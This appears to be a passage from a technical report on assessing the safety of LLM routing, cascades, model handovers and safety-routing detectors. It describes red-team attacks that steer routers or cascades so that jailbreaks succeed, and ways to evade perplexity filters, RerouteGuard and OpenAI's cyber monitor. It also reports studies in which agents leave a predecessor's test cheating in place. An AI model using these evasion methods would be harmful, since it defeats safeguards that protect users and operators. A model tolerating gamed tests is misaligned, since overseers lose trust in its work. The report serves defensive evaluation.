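Both teams treat upward steering mainly as a way to waste money, but it could be more dangerous than downward steering when users want expert help. In the invented product from earlier, the strong model receives 10% of harmful requests and complies with 1% of them, while the weak model complies with 8% of those it receives but almost never gives a usable answer. Suppose steering moves 90% of the weak model's requests to the strong model.

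| Per 100,000 harmful requests | Normal routing | After upward steering |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the strong model | 10,000 | 91,000 |
| Requests complied with | 7,300 | 1,630 |
| Usable expert answers | about 57 | about 456 |

The failure rate drops from 7.3% to 1.6%, while the number of usable answers rises eightfold. Counting only unsafe answers would make this attack look like an improvement. This result is a calculation, because neither team applied upward steering to harmful prompts and measured how useful the answers were.

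### The claim about GPT-5

On 19 August 2025, twelve days after GPT-5's launch, Adversa AI, a company that sells AI security services, announced that it had found this kind of weakness in ChatGPT. *PROMISQROUTE* describes a "fatal flaw" in which a few ordinary words in front of a request could send it to a cheaper model with weaker safeguards, where jailbreaks that no longer worked on GPT-5 would work again.

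Adversa's main evidence is a sequence of three trials. ChatGPT on its default setting refused a long jailbreak. When the testers added a short, innocent-sounding preface, it complied almost at once. When they manually selected the thinking model, it refused after nearly a minute. Adversa also reports a few other examples that worked, but no success rates.

Adversa inferred the switch from the speed of the reply, which may show that the product skipped its long reasoning but not which model answered. The testers had asked for GPT-4o in an earlier trial, but they acknowledged in the post that there was no guarantee it had answered. More than one model may even have been involved in a reply. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Fortune (2025) he believed that the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, though he couldn't confirm it.

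Chance could also have produced the pattern. A single model samples its answers at random, so it can refuse a prompt on one try and comply on the next. Adversa became suspicious because it saw ChatGPT do this and thought the behavior too variable for one model. If one model complied with the jailbreak half the time, three trials would come out as refusal, success, refusal one time in eight. The preface might also have been part of the jailbreak, making the same model more willing to answer. Adversa's investigation also began on 8 August, during a launch period in which OpenAI had to fix faulty routing.

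A better test became possible days later, on 12 August, when users gained the option to choose "Fast" or "Thinking" by hand. The testers could have sent the jailbreak many times to each setting, with and without the preface, and compared the results with those from "Auto". If the preface made no difference on "Fast" but raised the success rate on "Auto", routing would be the likely cause. If the preface helped just as much on "Fast", it was probably affecting the model rather than the routing.

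Some of Adversa's account conflicts with OpenAI's. Adversa names GPT-4 and GPT-5-nano as likely destinations and estimates that nano handled 20–25% of traffic, based on a chart that it warns readers not to trust fully. According to OpenAI, the nano model was for developers using the API, and ChatGPT switched to the mini models after users reached a usage limit. Requests more likely went to gpt-5-main, the ordinary fast model. Adversa also writes that the weak model "lacks safety training", but OpenAI says it trained all the GPT-5 models with safe-completions, a method that rewards safe answers instead of only teaching a model when to refuse.

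Models with the same training may not resist jailbreaks equally well, and OpenAI's own figures give Adversa some support. The router was designed to consider explicit intent in a user's message, so users could influence it. Moving every jailbroken request about non-violent crime from the reasoning model to the fast one would raise the failure rate from 0.5% to 6.6%. That would be a real loss of protection, but far smaller than the gap of more than 65 points between the two models that Zhang and colleagues used.

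Neither Adversa's post nor SecurityWeek's report, *GPT-5 Has a Vulnerability*, includes a response from OpenAI. SecurityWeek quotes only Adversa's chief executive, Alex Polyakov, and adds GPT-3.5 to the list of models that might answer. Zhang and colleagues go further, citing Adversa's post as a case of "malicious attackers" hijacking the GPT-5 router, although the post describes only the company's own trials. The estimate that routing saves OpenAI $1.86 billion a year also comes from Adversa, which assumed a billion requests a day, guessed what share went to each model and used prices per token.

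Adversa's claim is plausible but unproven. Users who could select "Fast" from the menu would also have gained little by steering the router, since they could choose the fast model directly. OpenAI has since removed the automatic switching that Adversa targeted, for Free and Go users in December 2025 and for Plus and Pro users in September 2026, so nobody can now repeat the experiment on those plans.

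### Detecting the added text

One defence is to look for strange text. Shafran and colleagues measured *perplexity*, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. In one example, a filter based on it caught 97% of altered requests and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. When they changed the search for steering strings to also aim for normal perplexity, the same filter caught none. The new strings were less effective on some routers but still diverted at least half of the requests that would have gone to the weak model in every test. Readable steering text doesn't need this adjustment, and a perplexity filter tested by Zhang and colleagues caught none of it.

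Zhang and colleagues built a more specialised detector, RerouteGuard. It uses a small language model, trained to recognise whether two requests are of the same kind, to compare each new request with four normal ones. If most comparisons suggest an attack, it blocks the request. The check takes about nine milliseconds. They report that RerouteGuard detects over 99% of attacks with an average false alarm rate below 2.5%, although in their conclusion they put that rate below 4%.

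| Test of the detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Benchmark questions, with new text from the same three attack methods | At least 99% classified correctly |
| 11,421 complex but innocent questions | About 4% wrongly flagged |
| Attacker who can see the detector's scores | No requests rerouted |
| Attacker with full knowledge of the router and detector | 26–32% of requests rerouted |
| Harmful prompts steered towards the weak model | No result published |

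The researchers tested the detector against attackers who knew about it, which many such studies don't do. Attackers with full knowledge of the detector succeeded more than a quarter of the time. Few outsiders would know a private detector that well, but an operator who installs a published one may be giving them that knowledge.

The missing result in the last row is a bigger problem for a safety assessment. The researchers trained the detector on simple questions, to stop attackers from sending those to the strong model, and also tested it on ordinary questions. Harmful prompts with jailbreaks attached look quite different. A simpler detector trained for comparison did well on open-ended questions but wrongly flagged more than 85% of normal exam and maths questions, so this kind of classifier can fail badly on unfamiliar text. RerouteGuard did not fail this way on those questions, but it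 might on jailbreaks.

If rerouting attempts are rare, even a 2.5% false alarm rate means that most blocked requests will be innocent. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are rerouting attempts. The detector would catch about 99 of them and also block roughly 2,500 innocent requests, so only about 4% of the blocked requests would be attacks. Operators might prefer to send flagged requests to a safe model instead of blocking them. Shafran and colleagues mention sending them all to the weak model, which makes sense if the attacker wants expensive answers. But if the attacker wants the model that refuses least, that could be the weak one. For safety, flagged requests should go to the model with the strongest safeguards for that kind of request.

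Other defences worked less well or cost more. Taking a majority vote among the four routers made almost no difference, because the same text steered most of them. Having a language model rewrite every request might remove the steering text, but it adds an expensive step and can make answers worse. An operator could also watch for accounts that reach one model unusually often, but Shafran and colleagues point out that some users simply ask harder questions and that an attacker can keep opening new accounts.

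### Ignoring the user's text, or protecting every model

Adversa prefers that routers never use a message's content to choose the model. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends a practical version of this for companies that build applications. The application's code labels each request with its task type, and the router chooses a model using that label, the customer's account type and a fixed list of safety rules. A user can't change any of these by rewording a message.

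Routing without using the message text works well when the application knows the task in advance, as a tool that only summarises invoices would. A general chat product has little information other than the message. If it ignores the text, it can't automatically send hard questions to a better model, so it has to use one model for everyone or let people choose. Letting people choose leaves no router to manipulate, but it also gives a malicious user direct access to every model offered.

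A router that learns from its traffic needs further protection. *Smart Model Routing* warns that an attacker who sends many requests and observes which model handles each one might be able to bias the router's later training. The GPT-5 router learned continuously from users' behaviour, including when they switched models. An assessor who tests only the wording of single requests would miss this slower steering.

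The other approach is to accept that some users will steer the router and limit what they gain. Polyakov suggested putting a safety check in front of the router, making every model as safe as the safest one, or both. Adversa's post proposes a common filter on all the models' answers. If this filter caught 80% of unsafe answers from either model in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the worst-case rate of unsafe answers would fall from 73.4% to about 15%, and the normal rate from 42.8% to about 9%. The attack would still work on the router, but it would add about 6 percentage points instead of 31.

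The 80% figure is an assumption, and a method that defeats a filter shared by all the models works on every model at once. The assessor should therefore measure the filter's catch rate separately for each model, using requests that include steering text. OpenAI's public account of GPT-5's biology safeguards doesn't establish that the fast model had the same monitoring as the reasoning model.

Equal safeguards on every model are the best protection against users who steer requests to a weaker model, because they don't depend on recognising the attack. They do less against users who steer requests to a stronger model for expert help, because even if every model refuses equally often, the stronger one gives better answers when it complies. Its safeguards therefore have to be good enough for a user who reaches it every time.

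## Testing cascades and changes of model during a task

The safety of a cascade depends on how the product judges the weak model's draft.

### One request through a two-stage cascade

Suppose someone asks an online shop's help chat how to claim a refund for goods they never bought. The weak model drafts an answer, and a judge, often a small classifier, scores it before the user sees anything. Depending on the score, the product releases the draft or sends the request to a stronger model. This judge is part of the product, separate from any judge the assessor uses to grade the final answers.

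A judge trained only to recognise good answers may well release a clear, complete guide to defrauding the shop. It may also treat a refusal as an unanswered question and escalate the request to a second model, which might comply. A garbled draft would have helped nobody, but its low score can likewise send the request to a model that could answer it properly.

Some cascades use the weak model's own confidence to decide whether to pass a question to a stronger model. *From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard version, in which the product releases the weak model's answer if the confidence reaches a threshold. The operator sets the threshold using questions with known answers, so that released answers are very likely to meet a chosen accuracy target. This guarantee covers correctness, but a correct answer can still be dangerous. The weak model may also be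 confident in its refusals, and the cascade would then release them. An assessor should therefore count how many refusals the cascade escalates.

A better judge would score safety and quality separately. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of AI safety in African languages, has a grading category for well-written answers that handle a risk badly, and it distinguishes real refusals from answers that fail to help only because they are incoherent. *RADE* (2026) argues that routing should also reflect how severe a failure would be, so a product might apply a stricter test to a draft about medicine doses than to one about parcels.

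### The failure rate of a cascade

A cascade can fail by releasing an unsafe draft or by escalating a request that the strong model then answers unsafely. Let $u$ be the fraction of harmful requests for which the weak model writes an unsafe draft, and $a$ the fraction of those drafts that the judge releases. Let $e$ be the fraction of all harmful requests that the product escalates, and $v$ the strong model's failure rate on them. The cascade's failure rate is

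$$
F = ua + ev
$$

The table gives results per 1,000 harmful requests for two invented products, each tested with two judges. The quality-only judge releases 90% of unsafe drafts and escalates 70% of safe ones, which are mostly refusals. The judge that also checks safety releases 10% of unsafe drafts and escalates 5% of safe ones.

| Models' own failure rates | What the judge checks | Unsafe drafts released | Requests escalated | Unsafe answers after escalation | Cascade's failure rate |
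|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak 8%, strong 1% | Quality | 72 | 652 | 6.5 | 7.9% |
| Weak 8%, strong 1% | Quality and safety | 8 | 118 | 1.2 | 0.9% |
| Weak 2%, strong 10% | Quality | 18 | 688 | 68.8 | 8.7% |
| Weak 2%, strong 10% | Quality and safety | 2 | 67 | 6.7 | 0.9% |

With the quality-only judge, the product with the safer strong model fails almost as often as its weak model would alone, even though the strong model answers nearly two-thirds of the requests. The product with the safer weak model fails more than four times as often as that model would alone, because the judge keeps passing requests to the more compliant strong model after the weak model refuses them.

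The safety judge makes both cascades safer than either of their models. That result assumes the strong model fails no more often on escalated requests than on others. This is optimistic because a jailbreak that works on one model may work on the other. In the product where the strong model fails on 10 requests in 1,000, all 10 might be among the 80 on which the weak model fails. The strong model would then fail on about 9 of the 72 requests escalated after the judge caught an unsafe draft, and the cascade's failure rate would be 1.7% instead of 0.9%.

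The product could also end a request instead of escalating it. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) describes a cascade that gives no answer if any model's confidence falls below a lower threshold. An operator could similarly use a safety score to block unsafe drafts. In the product with the more compliant strong model, this would reduce the failure rate from about 0.9% to 0.7%, but users would get no answer when the judge wrongly scored a harmless draft as unsafe.

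Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, apply the same kind of sum to wrong answers in a cascade of any length. They argue that a cascade will be less accurate than its strongest model if that model would do at least as well as the earlier models on the requests those models answer themselves, and better on some. This condition failed in one of their own tests, on headlines about the gold price, where the strong model scored 76% alone and the cascade scored 78%. The condition is even less dependable for safety, because the more capable model may also be more willing to answer harmful requests.

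### Attacking the weak model and the judge together

Sun and colleagues also attacked 33 cascades, using nine datasets and 12 models. Their software searches for a short string to add to a request. Part of the string targets the weak model's answer and part targets the judge's decision, whereas an attack on a stand-alone router has to change only one decision.

They report that the attack cut accuracy by up to 84.6%, raised token cost by up to 148.9% and raised jailbreak success by up to 81.4%. These are relative changes, not percentage points. The accuracy figure comes from reading questions, where accuracy fell from 81.0% to 12.5%, or 68.5 points. The 81.4% is the relative fall in the share of harmful requests that the cascade handled safely, from 97% to 18%, so the share of successful jailbreaks rose from 3% to 82%, or 79 points.

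No attacker would get all of these at once, because the accuracy and jailbreak maxima come from a setting that stops the judge from escalating bad drafts, while the cost maximum comes from one that sends everything to the strong model. Even under the second setting, which removed most of the savings, the two-stage cascades cost less than sending every ordinary request straight to the strong model.

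The typical results are also less dramatic. When Sun and colleagues attacked two-stage cascades with full access to the weak model and judge, accuracy fell by a median of 71% (55 percentage points) across nine tests, and cost rose by a median of 55%. Strings made on one cascade reduced accuracy by 23–64% on other two-stage cascades of open models, and by 17–25% on cascades of commercial models, which the researchers could reach only through an API.

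The commercial results are still a reason for concern. One cascade used Grok 3 mini as the weak model and Claude Opus 4.5 as the strong one. The added string reduced the cascade's accuracy from 94% to 74.5%, while Opus alone lost only 6 points. An assessor who tested only the strong model would have missed most of the drop in accuracy.

The jailbreak results cover only small open models. Sun and colleagues tested 200 plainly worded harmful requests on a two-stage cascade that used a version of Qwen2.5 as the weak model.

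| Text added to the request | Requests escalated | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 3% |
| Random text | 77.5% | 15.5% |
| String aimed at the weak model | 78.5% | 19% |
| String aimed at the judge | 53% | 34% |
| String aimed at both, to keep unsafe drafts | 22.5% | 82% |
| String aimed at both, to escalate everything | 91.5% | 13.5% |

Random text accounts for some of the increase, but the combined attack raised the rate far more than a string aimed at either part. The judge was presumably trained to accept refusals, since this test counted a refusal as a correct answer. Even a judge that recognises unsafe drafts in normal use may therefore miss them under attack. Sun and colleagues say that the cascade was much easier to jailbreak than the strong model alone, but their results table gives the strong model's failure rate only on unaltered requests (1.5%). A fair comparison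 would also test the strong model on the altered requests.

Even the most effective simple filter, at its strictest setting, stopped about 80% of attacks on the headline task and interfered with 46% of ordinary requests. An assessor should test the judge under attack as well as on ordinary drafts, and record the draft, the score, the decision and the final answer for each request. An assessor who has only the final answers cannot tell whether the judge or the strong model failed.

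### What the second model inherits

In the cascade above, the strong model starts again from the user's request. Many products instead change models partway through a conversation or an *agent* task, in which a model works through many steps using tools. The new model then continues from text it didn't write, and perhaps from files another model edited. Tests of each model on fresh conversations cannot show how it behaves after such a switch.

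A model can perform differently when it takes over a conversation from another model. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write every reply except the last, which a second model wrote. They compared this with the second model writing the whole conversation, for all 72 ordered pairs of nine models. On a test of following accumulated instructions, the switch changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points. GPT-5 nano did 13 points better after Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier replies, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did about 8 points worse after GPT-5 nano had. A quarter of the pairs differed significantly from the no-switch result at the 5% level, far more than chance would produce.

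Longer tasks show a similar pattern. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) ran 58,000 coding attempts, most of them with a change of model. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 79.2% of the tasks alone, but 69.2% when it took over from the weaker Haiku 4.5 with the full record of earlier work. Removing the record but keeping the edited files raised Opus's score to 72.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 67.5% to 79.7%. When a stronger model went first, the weaker models did better if they could read its record. Inherited text can therefore pass on both mistakes and useful work, and a model's score from a fresh start may poorly predict its performance after a switch.

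These studies measured the quality of the work. The evidence on safety is newer and thinner, but it points the same way:

- In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a weaker model has already done something wrong, such as cheating on a coding test, before another takes over. Leading models handled 81% of these takeovers properly, compared with 97% of the same tasks when they started them themselves. Often the new model pointed out the cheating but left it in place.
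- *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares a direct attack on a model with a handover of a task that has already turned unsafe. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, 9 of 20 scenarios became harmful only after the handover, and none changed the other way. With Qwen3.8 27B, two became harmful and one became harmless, which could easily be chance.

A model may also become less likely to refuse as a conversation goes on, before any switch. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), models that had refused at first complied more often as the user persisted. Earlier unsafe replies may be part of the reason, because they stay in the text the model reads, though the study does not show that they are the sole cause. If so, switching to a safer model would not remove their influence.

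A product that passes on a summary instead of the full record creates a different risk, because the summary can weaken instructions. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), agents always followed a firm instruction to stop when they received it directly, but only about 66% of the time when the handover put it after a deadline or left the missing approval for someone later to settle. The new model also has to know what is already finished. *Do Not Restart* (2026) describes an agent asked to pay an invoice and send the receipt. If the model changes after the payment, the new one should send the receipt without paying again.

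Some products pass text from one model to another in less obvious ways. In *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026), a tiny model on the user's device writes the opening words of a reply and a large model in the cloud continues it. The researchers tried 80 requests that a model should not answer. The tiny model refused 31, and the large model steered 33 of the other 49 to a harmless reply. The remaining 16, a fifth of the total, were failures. A tester would have to send the same 80 requests to the large model alone to find out how many of those failures came from the tiny model's opening.

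Wu and colleagues propose a system that stores the strong model's answer to an escalated question, along with general advice on similar problems, and adds both to the weak model's prompt when a related question arrives. This can save money, but an unsafe answer could end up in later prompts. A test that starts with an empty store would miss this.

### Why replaying a logged run misjudges a switch

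Running an agent is expensive, so developers often test routers on logs of earlier runs. This works well for a single question that both models have already answered, because the tester can look up the answer from whichever model the router chooses.

An agent's next step depends on the result of its last one, so a log of one model's run may not show what would have happened if another model had taken over partway through. Suppose model A is clearing space on a server. It lists the files, asks the owner which ones matter and deletes the rest. If model B had taken over after the listing, it might have deleted an important folder at once. In the rest of the log, that folder still exists and the owner has answered a question that model B never asked. Replaying those steps to test model B would make it look as cautious as model A.

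In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured how long the log stays valid after a switch between models. The study used two Qwen models on coding tasks and switched between them 30% or 70% of the way through a run. After an early switch, the new model's first action differed from the log about three-quarters of the time. On average, the log remained valid for 3% to 8% of the remaining steps after an early switch and 34% to 39% after a late one.

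Gonuguntla also let the original model continue from each point, because its actions can vary even without a switch. In these controls, the smaller model's first action differed from the one in its log 35% of the time, and the larger model's differed 6% of the time. Without the controls, a tester would have attributed some ordinary variation to the switch.

The study also tested whether replay could predict success, using the second model's own logged attempt at the same task. The predictions agreed with the live results 97% to 100% of the time, but only because nearly every attempt failed. Replay missed all three successes that followed a switch and predicted two that never happened, so always predicting failure would have been more accurate.

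Five cases are too few to estimate how often replay gets the outcome wrong. The models were also small, worked under tight limits and solved at most 3% of the tasks without a switch. The evidence that their actions changed is much stronger, and the reason they changed applies to any agent whose actions affect what it sees next. The study did not measure safety, but a replay that describes the wrong files and messages can't reliably show which harmful actions a model would take.

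Logs are still useful up to the switch. Khraishi and colleagues suggest giving a new model the earlier part of real conversations and checking its next reply. This is a sound test of that one reply, because the new model writes it during the test. To learn what happens later, the tester has to let the conversation or task continue.

### Branching a run at the switch

In a branching test, the assessor saves a run at the moment of the switch and continues it live from there. This means restoring the files, messages and results of earlier actions in an isolated copy of the environment, with dummy accounts in place of real ones. Gonuguntla did this by rerunning the recorded commands in a fresh copy, where 99.99% of the 11,702 commands gave the same return codes as before. Tasks that involve websites or other people will be harder to restore.

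The assessor then runs three versions of the task.

| Which model continues | Where it starts | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The saved point | How safe the product is after the switch |
| Original model | The saved point | What would have happened without a switch |
| New model | The beginning | How safe the new model is without inherited work |

If the new model behaves much less safely when it starts from the saved point than when it starts from the beginning, the inherited work is probably the reason. But the remaining part of the task may also be riskier than the task as a whole. The original model's results from the saved point help to check this.

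The assessor should give the new model exactly what the product would, whether that is the full history, a summary, or only the files. *AgentBaton* (2026), which used newer models and switched 30% or 75% of the way through each run, found that the best way to pass on context depended on the direction of the switch. When a cheaper model passed work to a more capable one, a log file generally worked at least as well as the full history. In the other direction, the full history usually worked better for two of the three capable models. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) gives new models the same recorded tasks with different forms of context, so a tester can separate the effect of the handover from that of the model.

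A usage limit can force a switch at any stage of a task, but an escalation is more likely when the weak model is struggling. An assessor who branches runs at random points would therefore include too few of the messy situations that the strong model takes over in practice. It makes sense to branch runs where the product actually switches models and, separately, to construct some runs in which the original model has already broken a rule. The constructed runs show how well the new model recovers, but not how often users will meet the problem.

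Assessors need to test only the switches that the product can make. Nine models form 72 ordered pairs, but a product with one fallback may have only one possible switch. For each switch, assessors should separately count new harmful actions, inherited problems that the second model leaves in place, repeated actions and restrictions lost in the switch, because a single score for completing the task would hide these differences.

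Smaller effects take more runs to detect. The drop from 97% to 81% in the takeover tests means failures rose from 3% to 19%. An assessor needs roughly 60 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise that large. Detecting a rise from 1% to 3% would take nearly 800 of each. Where that is too expensive, the assessor can concentrate on the switches where a mistake would do the most harm.

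## Testing routing that is itself a safeguard

Some products switch models to make answers safer. ChatGPT has sent messages from distressed users to a model that OpenAI expected to respond more carefully. Anthropic's Claude apps pass flagged requests about hacking or biology to a less capable model. Both designs use a detector to determine from the conversation whether to switch, but its mistakes have different consequences in each.

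| | Switch to a more careful model | Switch to a less capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical request | A user writes about not wanting to live | A user asks for a working software exploit |
| Detector misses it | A vulnerable person gets the default model's answer | A possible attacker gets the strongest model's help |
| Detector raises a false alarm | A slower reply, perhaps in an unwelcome tone | A worse answer to an honest question |
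| Does the user try to avoid detection? | Usually not | Often |

An assessor also has to check that the model receiving the rerouted requests suits the kind of harm involved. It may be sensible to route an attacker to a model that can't write a good exploit, but that model may be a poor choice for someone in a crisis.

### Distressed users in ChatGPT

OpenAI published its plan for ChatGPT on 2 September 2025 in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. It said it would soon send some conversations to a reasoning model such as gpt-5-thinking when its system detected "signs of acute distress", whichever model the user had selected (quoted in Reece, 2025). OpenAI considered reasoning models more careful because it trained them with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to think about safety rules before answering. OpenAI also said that these models were better at resisting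 manipulation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will add new safety features to ChatGPT after criticism*.

Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o objected to how their conversations were being handled. Turley replied, in a statement reproduced by Willison, that OpenAI had started testing the new system, and compared it to the existing practice of sending hard questions to a reasoning model. He said the system was triggered by conversations that "touch on sensitive and emotional topics", which is a much broader category than acute distress. A message about a bereavement or a divorce could fit that description without showing acute distress.

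The users' objection had some merit, because ChatGPT overrode their choice of model and named the active one only if they asked. Someone who found the replies suddenly colder might not have known why. On the other hand, a person in a crisis is badly placed to decide which model handles crises best, and a prominent notice of the switch could itself upset them. To weigh the objection, an assessor would need to know how often ChatGPT switched people who were in no danger, and Turley's reply doesn't establish that.

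The assessor can write messages that range from ordinary sadness to an explicit emergency and record where switching begins. Some should use the same alarming words in a harmless context, as a novelist or a nurse might. The test also needs whole conversations. ChatGPT routed each message separately, so a user who wrote something alarming and then "never mind, I'm fine" might have been back with the default model for the second message. A person can also reveal a risk gradually, with no single message that would trigger a switch. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described updates meant to recognise risk that emerges over time.

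### Separating routing from retraining

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI released a retrained version of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and said the update reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with the one from 15 August. The table gives failure rates, calculated from OpenAI's scores for safe answers.

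| Type of conversation | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of delusions, psychosis or mania | 72.7% | 7.4% |
| Unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 49.3% | 2.4% |
| Requests for self-harm instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% |
| Expressed intent to self-harm | 12.6% | 6.7% |

These are two versions of one model, so the fall from 72.7% to 7.4% comes from retraining and is not evidence that routing works.

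These rates also don't describe ordinary conversations, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models had handled badly. This selection makes the older model look worse than it would on a fresh sample, and some of its failures would disappear by chance on a second try. That could explain a few points of the improvement, but hardly 65.

The same figures show how retraining can prevent more failures than routing, since it improves answers even in conversations a detector would miss. Suppose OpenAI had kept the August model and added a router that caught 70% of the conversations in the first row and sent them to a model that failed on 7.4%. The product would still have failed on about 27%, because the August model would have answered the other 30%.

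On the day of the update, OpenAI also began routing distressed users to the new GPT-5 Instant. Routing then changed nothing for people already using that model, but it could still help those who had selected an older one such as GPT-4o. OpenAI could measure that benefit by running the same conversations with GPT-4o selected, once with safety routing on and once with it off. Outsiders can't turn the routing off, but they could compare replies to matched messages just above and just below the routing threshold. This is weaker evidence because the messages differ.

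### Products that switch to a less capable model

OpenAI used the other design for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. This was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity, a level at which a model could remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor for conversations, like the one for GPT-5's biology safeguards, with a fast classifier followed by a reasoning model. OpenAI uses the results to send "some high-risk traffic" to less capable models and to identify accounts for further investigation.

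Security professionals often make the same requests as attackers. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* warned that the monitors might affect legitimate work, and OpenAI lets users verify their identity to keep access to advanced capabilities. On OpenAI's developer interface, according to its documentation, suspicious traffic above a threshold can lead to an error message and a temporary loss of access, so a test run through that interface may never reach a substitute model.

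Anthropic would release Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 only if some requests were routed to another model, because it judged that Fable 5 could give serious help to people planning cyberattacks or dangerous biological research. Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, answered flagged requests on those subjects. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Vetted organisations could use Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

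The rules have since become more detailed. Two Anthropic help pages, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, describe the current rules.

| Model selected | Flagged request | Model that answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 | Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 | Biology with peaceful and harmful uses; some work on building advanced AI models | Opus 5 |
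| Opus 5.5 | Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | Biology with peaceful and harmful uses; some work on building advanced AI models | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 |

Anthropic blocks attempts to extract a model's private reasoning instead of sending them to another model. Opus 5 doesn't switch to another model for biology requests because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 of the long research tasks that cause the most concern.

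These switches are much easier to observe than ChatGPT's. The Claude apps show a notice and label the reply with the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the less capable model until the user switches back. Users can also turn automatic switching off, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation. On Anthropic's developer interface, switching is off unless the customer sets it up, so two companies' products that are both sold as "Claude Fable 5.2" may handle flagged requests differently.

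The detectors read files, search results and stored memories as well as the user's message. An assessor should therefore also test harmless requests with alarming attachments, such as a request to correct the spelling in a virology paper.

### How much a detector reduces the failure rate

The average from earlier in the report can be written in terms of the detector. Let $c$ be the fraction of sensitive requests that the detector catches, $f_c$ the careful model's failure rate on those it catches, and $f_m$ the default model's failure rate on those it misses. The product's failure rate on sensitive requests is

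$$
F = c f_c + (1-c) f_m
$$

Suppose the default model fails on 8% of sensitive requests, the careful model fails on 1%, and the detector catches 70%. If the missed requests are no harder than the rest, the product fails on 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 8%, or 3.1%.

The missed requests may well be harder, though, because a detector and a model can miss the same thing, such as a suicidal thought expressed as a joke. Suppose the default model fails on 15% of the missed requests. The product's failure rate is then 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 15%, or 5.2%. If the default model's overall failure rate is still 8%, it would fail on only 5% of the requests that the detector catches. The router is therefore redirecting requests that were already fairly safe, and it removes 2.8 percentage points of failures instead of 4.9.

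The detector's catch rate alone won't reveal this problem, so an assessor can have the default model answer every sensitive test request, including those the detector caught, and compare its failure rates on the caught and missed requests.

False alarms depend on how rare sensitive requests are. If 1% of a million messages are sensitive and the detector wrongly flags 2% of the others, it raises 19,800 false alarms, nearly twice the number of sensitive messages.

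| Per million messages | Missed requests typical | Missed requests harder |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive messages caught | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Other messages switched by mistake | 19,800 | 19,800 |
| Unsafe answers without routing | 800 | 800 |
| Unsafe answers with routing | 310 | 520 |
| Mistaken switches per unsafe answer avoided | 40 | 71 |

Only 26% of the switched messages are sensitive. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistaken switch does. Slowing forty replies slightly seems acceptable if switching prevents one dangerous answer to a suicidal person, but giving doctors forty wrong answers would be harder to justify.

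### The error rates that developers report

OpenAI reports *recall* and *precision* for the monitor on GPT-5.3-Codex. Recall is the share of dangerous items that the monitor catches, and precision is the share of flagged items that are dangerous.

| Part of the monitor | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier: is this about cybersecurity? | Over 90% | Not given |
| Reasoning model, on users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
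| Reasoning model, on the model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

If the two stages missed prompts independently, and the first caught exactly 90%, together they would catch about 70%, as in the example. The real figure for ordinary traffic is probably higher, because OpenAI tested the second stage on borderline cases and on jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version. The monitor also checks the response, so it can catch requests it missed in the prompt. The precision figures don't apply to ordinary traffic either, because precision falls when dangerous requests are rarer. OpenAI says it accepted false alarms to catch more dangerous requests.

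Average recall is a reasonable guide when users aren't trying to avoid the detector, but an attacker can keep rewording a request. If each wording had an independent 22.2% chance of getting past the monitor, five wordings would give a 71% chance of at least one success. OpenAI also tracks repeated violations by the same account, which should make repeated attempts riskier.

OpenAI's outside testers spent 3,526 hours trying to defeat the reasoning monitor. They found six jailbreaks that worked on all six sample requests and 14 that worked on at least four. In a separate exercise, they confirmed 132 cases where the monitor should have acted but didn't. UK AISI needed about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests when allowed 200 tries at each. Because the monitor blocked flagged content in these tests, the results show how often an attacker could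 get past it, but not what help the attacker would get from the less capable model after a switch.

Anthropic reports fewer numbers for its biology detector. It writes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, and that an August update reduced biology-related switches by about 85%. The reduction is an improvement only if the requests now reaching Fable 5 are harmless. Anthropic says it verified that the new detector would "still generally trigger" on dangerous content. An assessor would want recall figures instead, measured on the same dangerous requests before and after the update.

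Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the detectors fired consistently across all the cyber capability tests, so the tests in effect measured Opus 4.8 instead of Fable. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 would, and it published no separate cyber scores for Fable.

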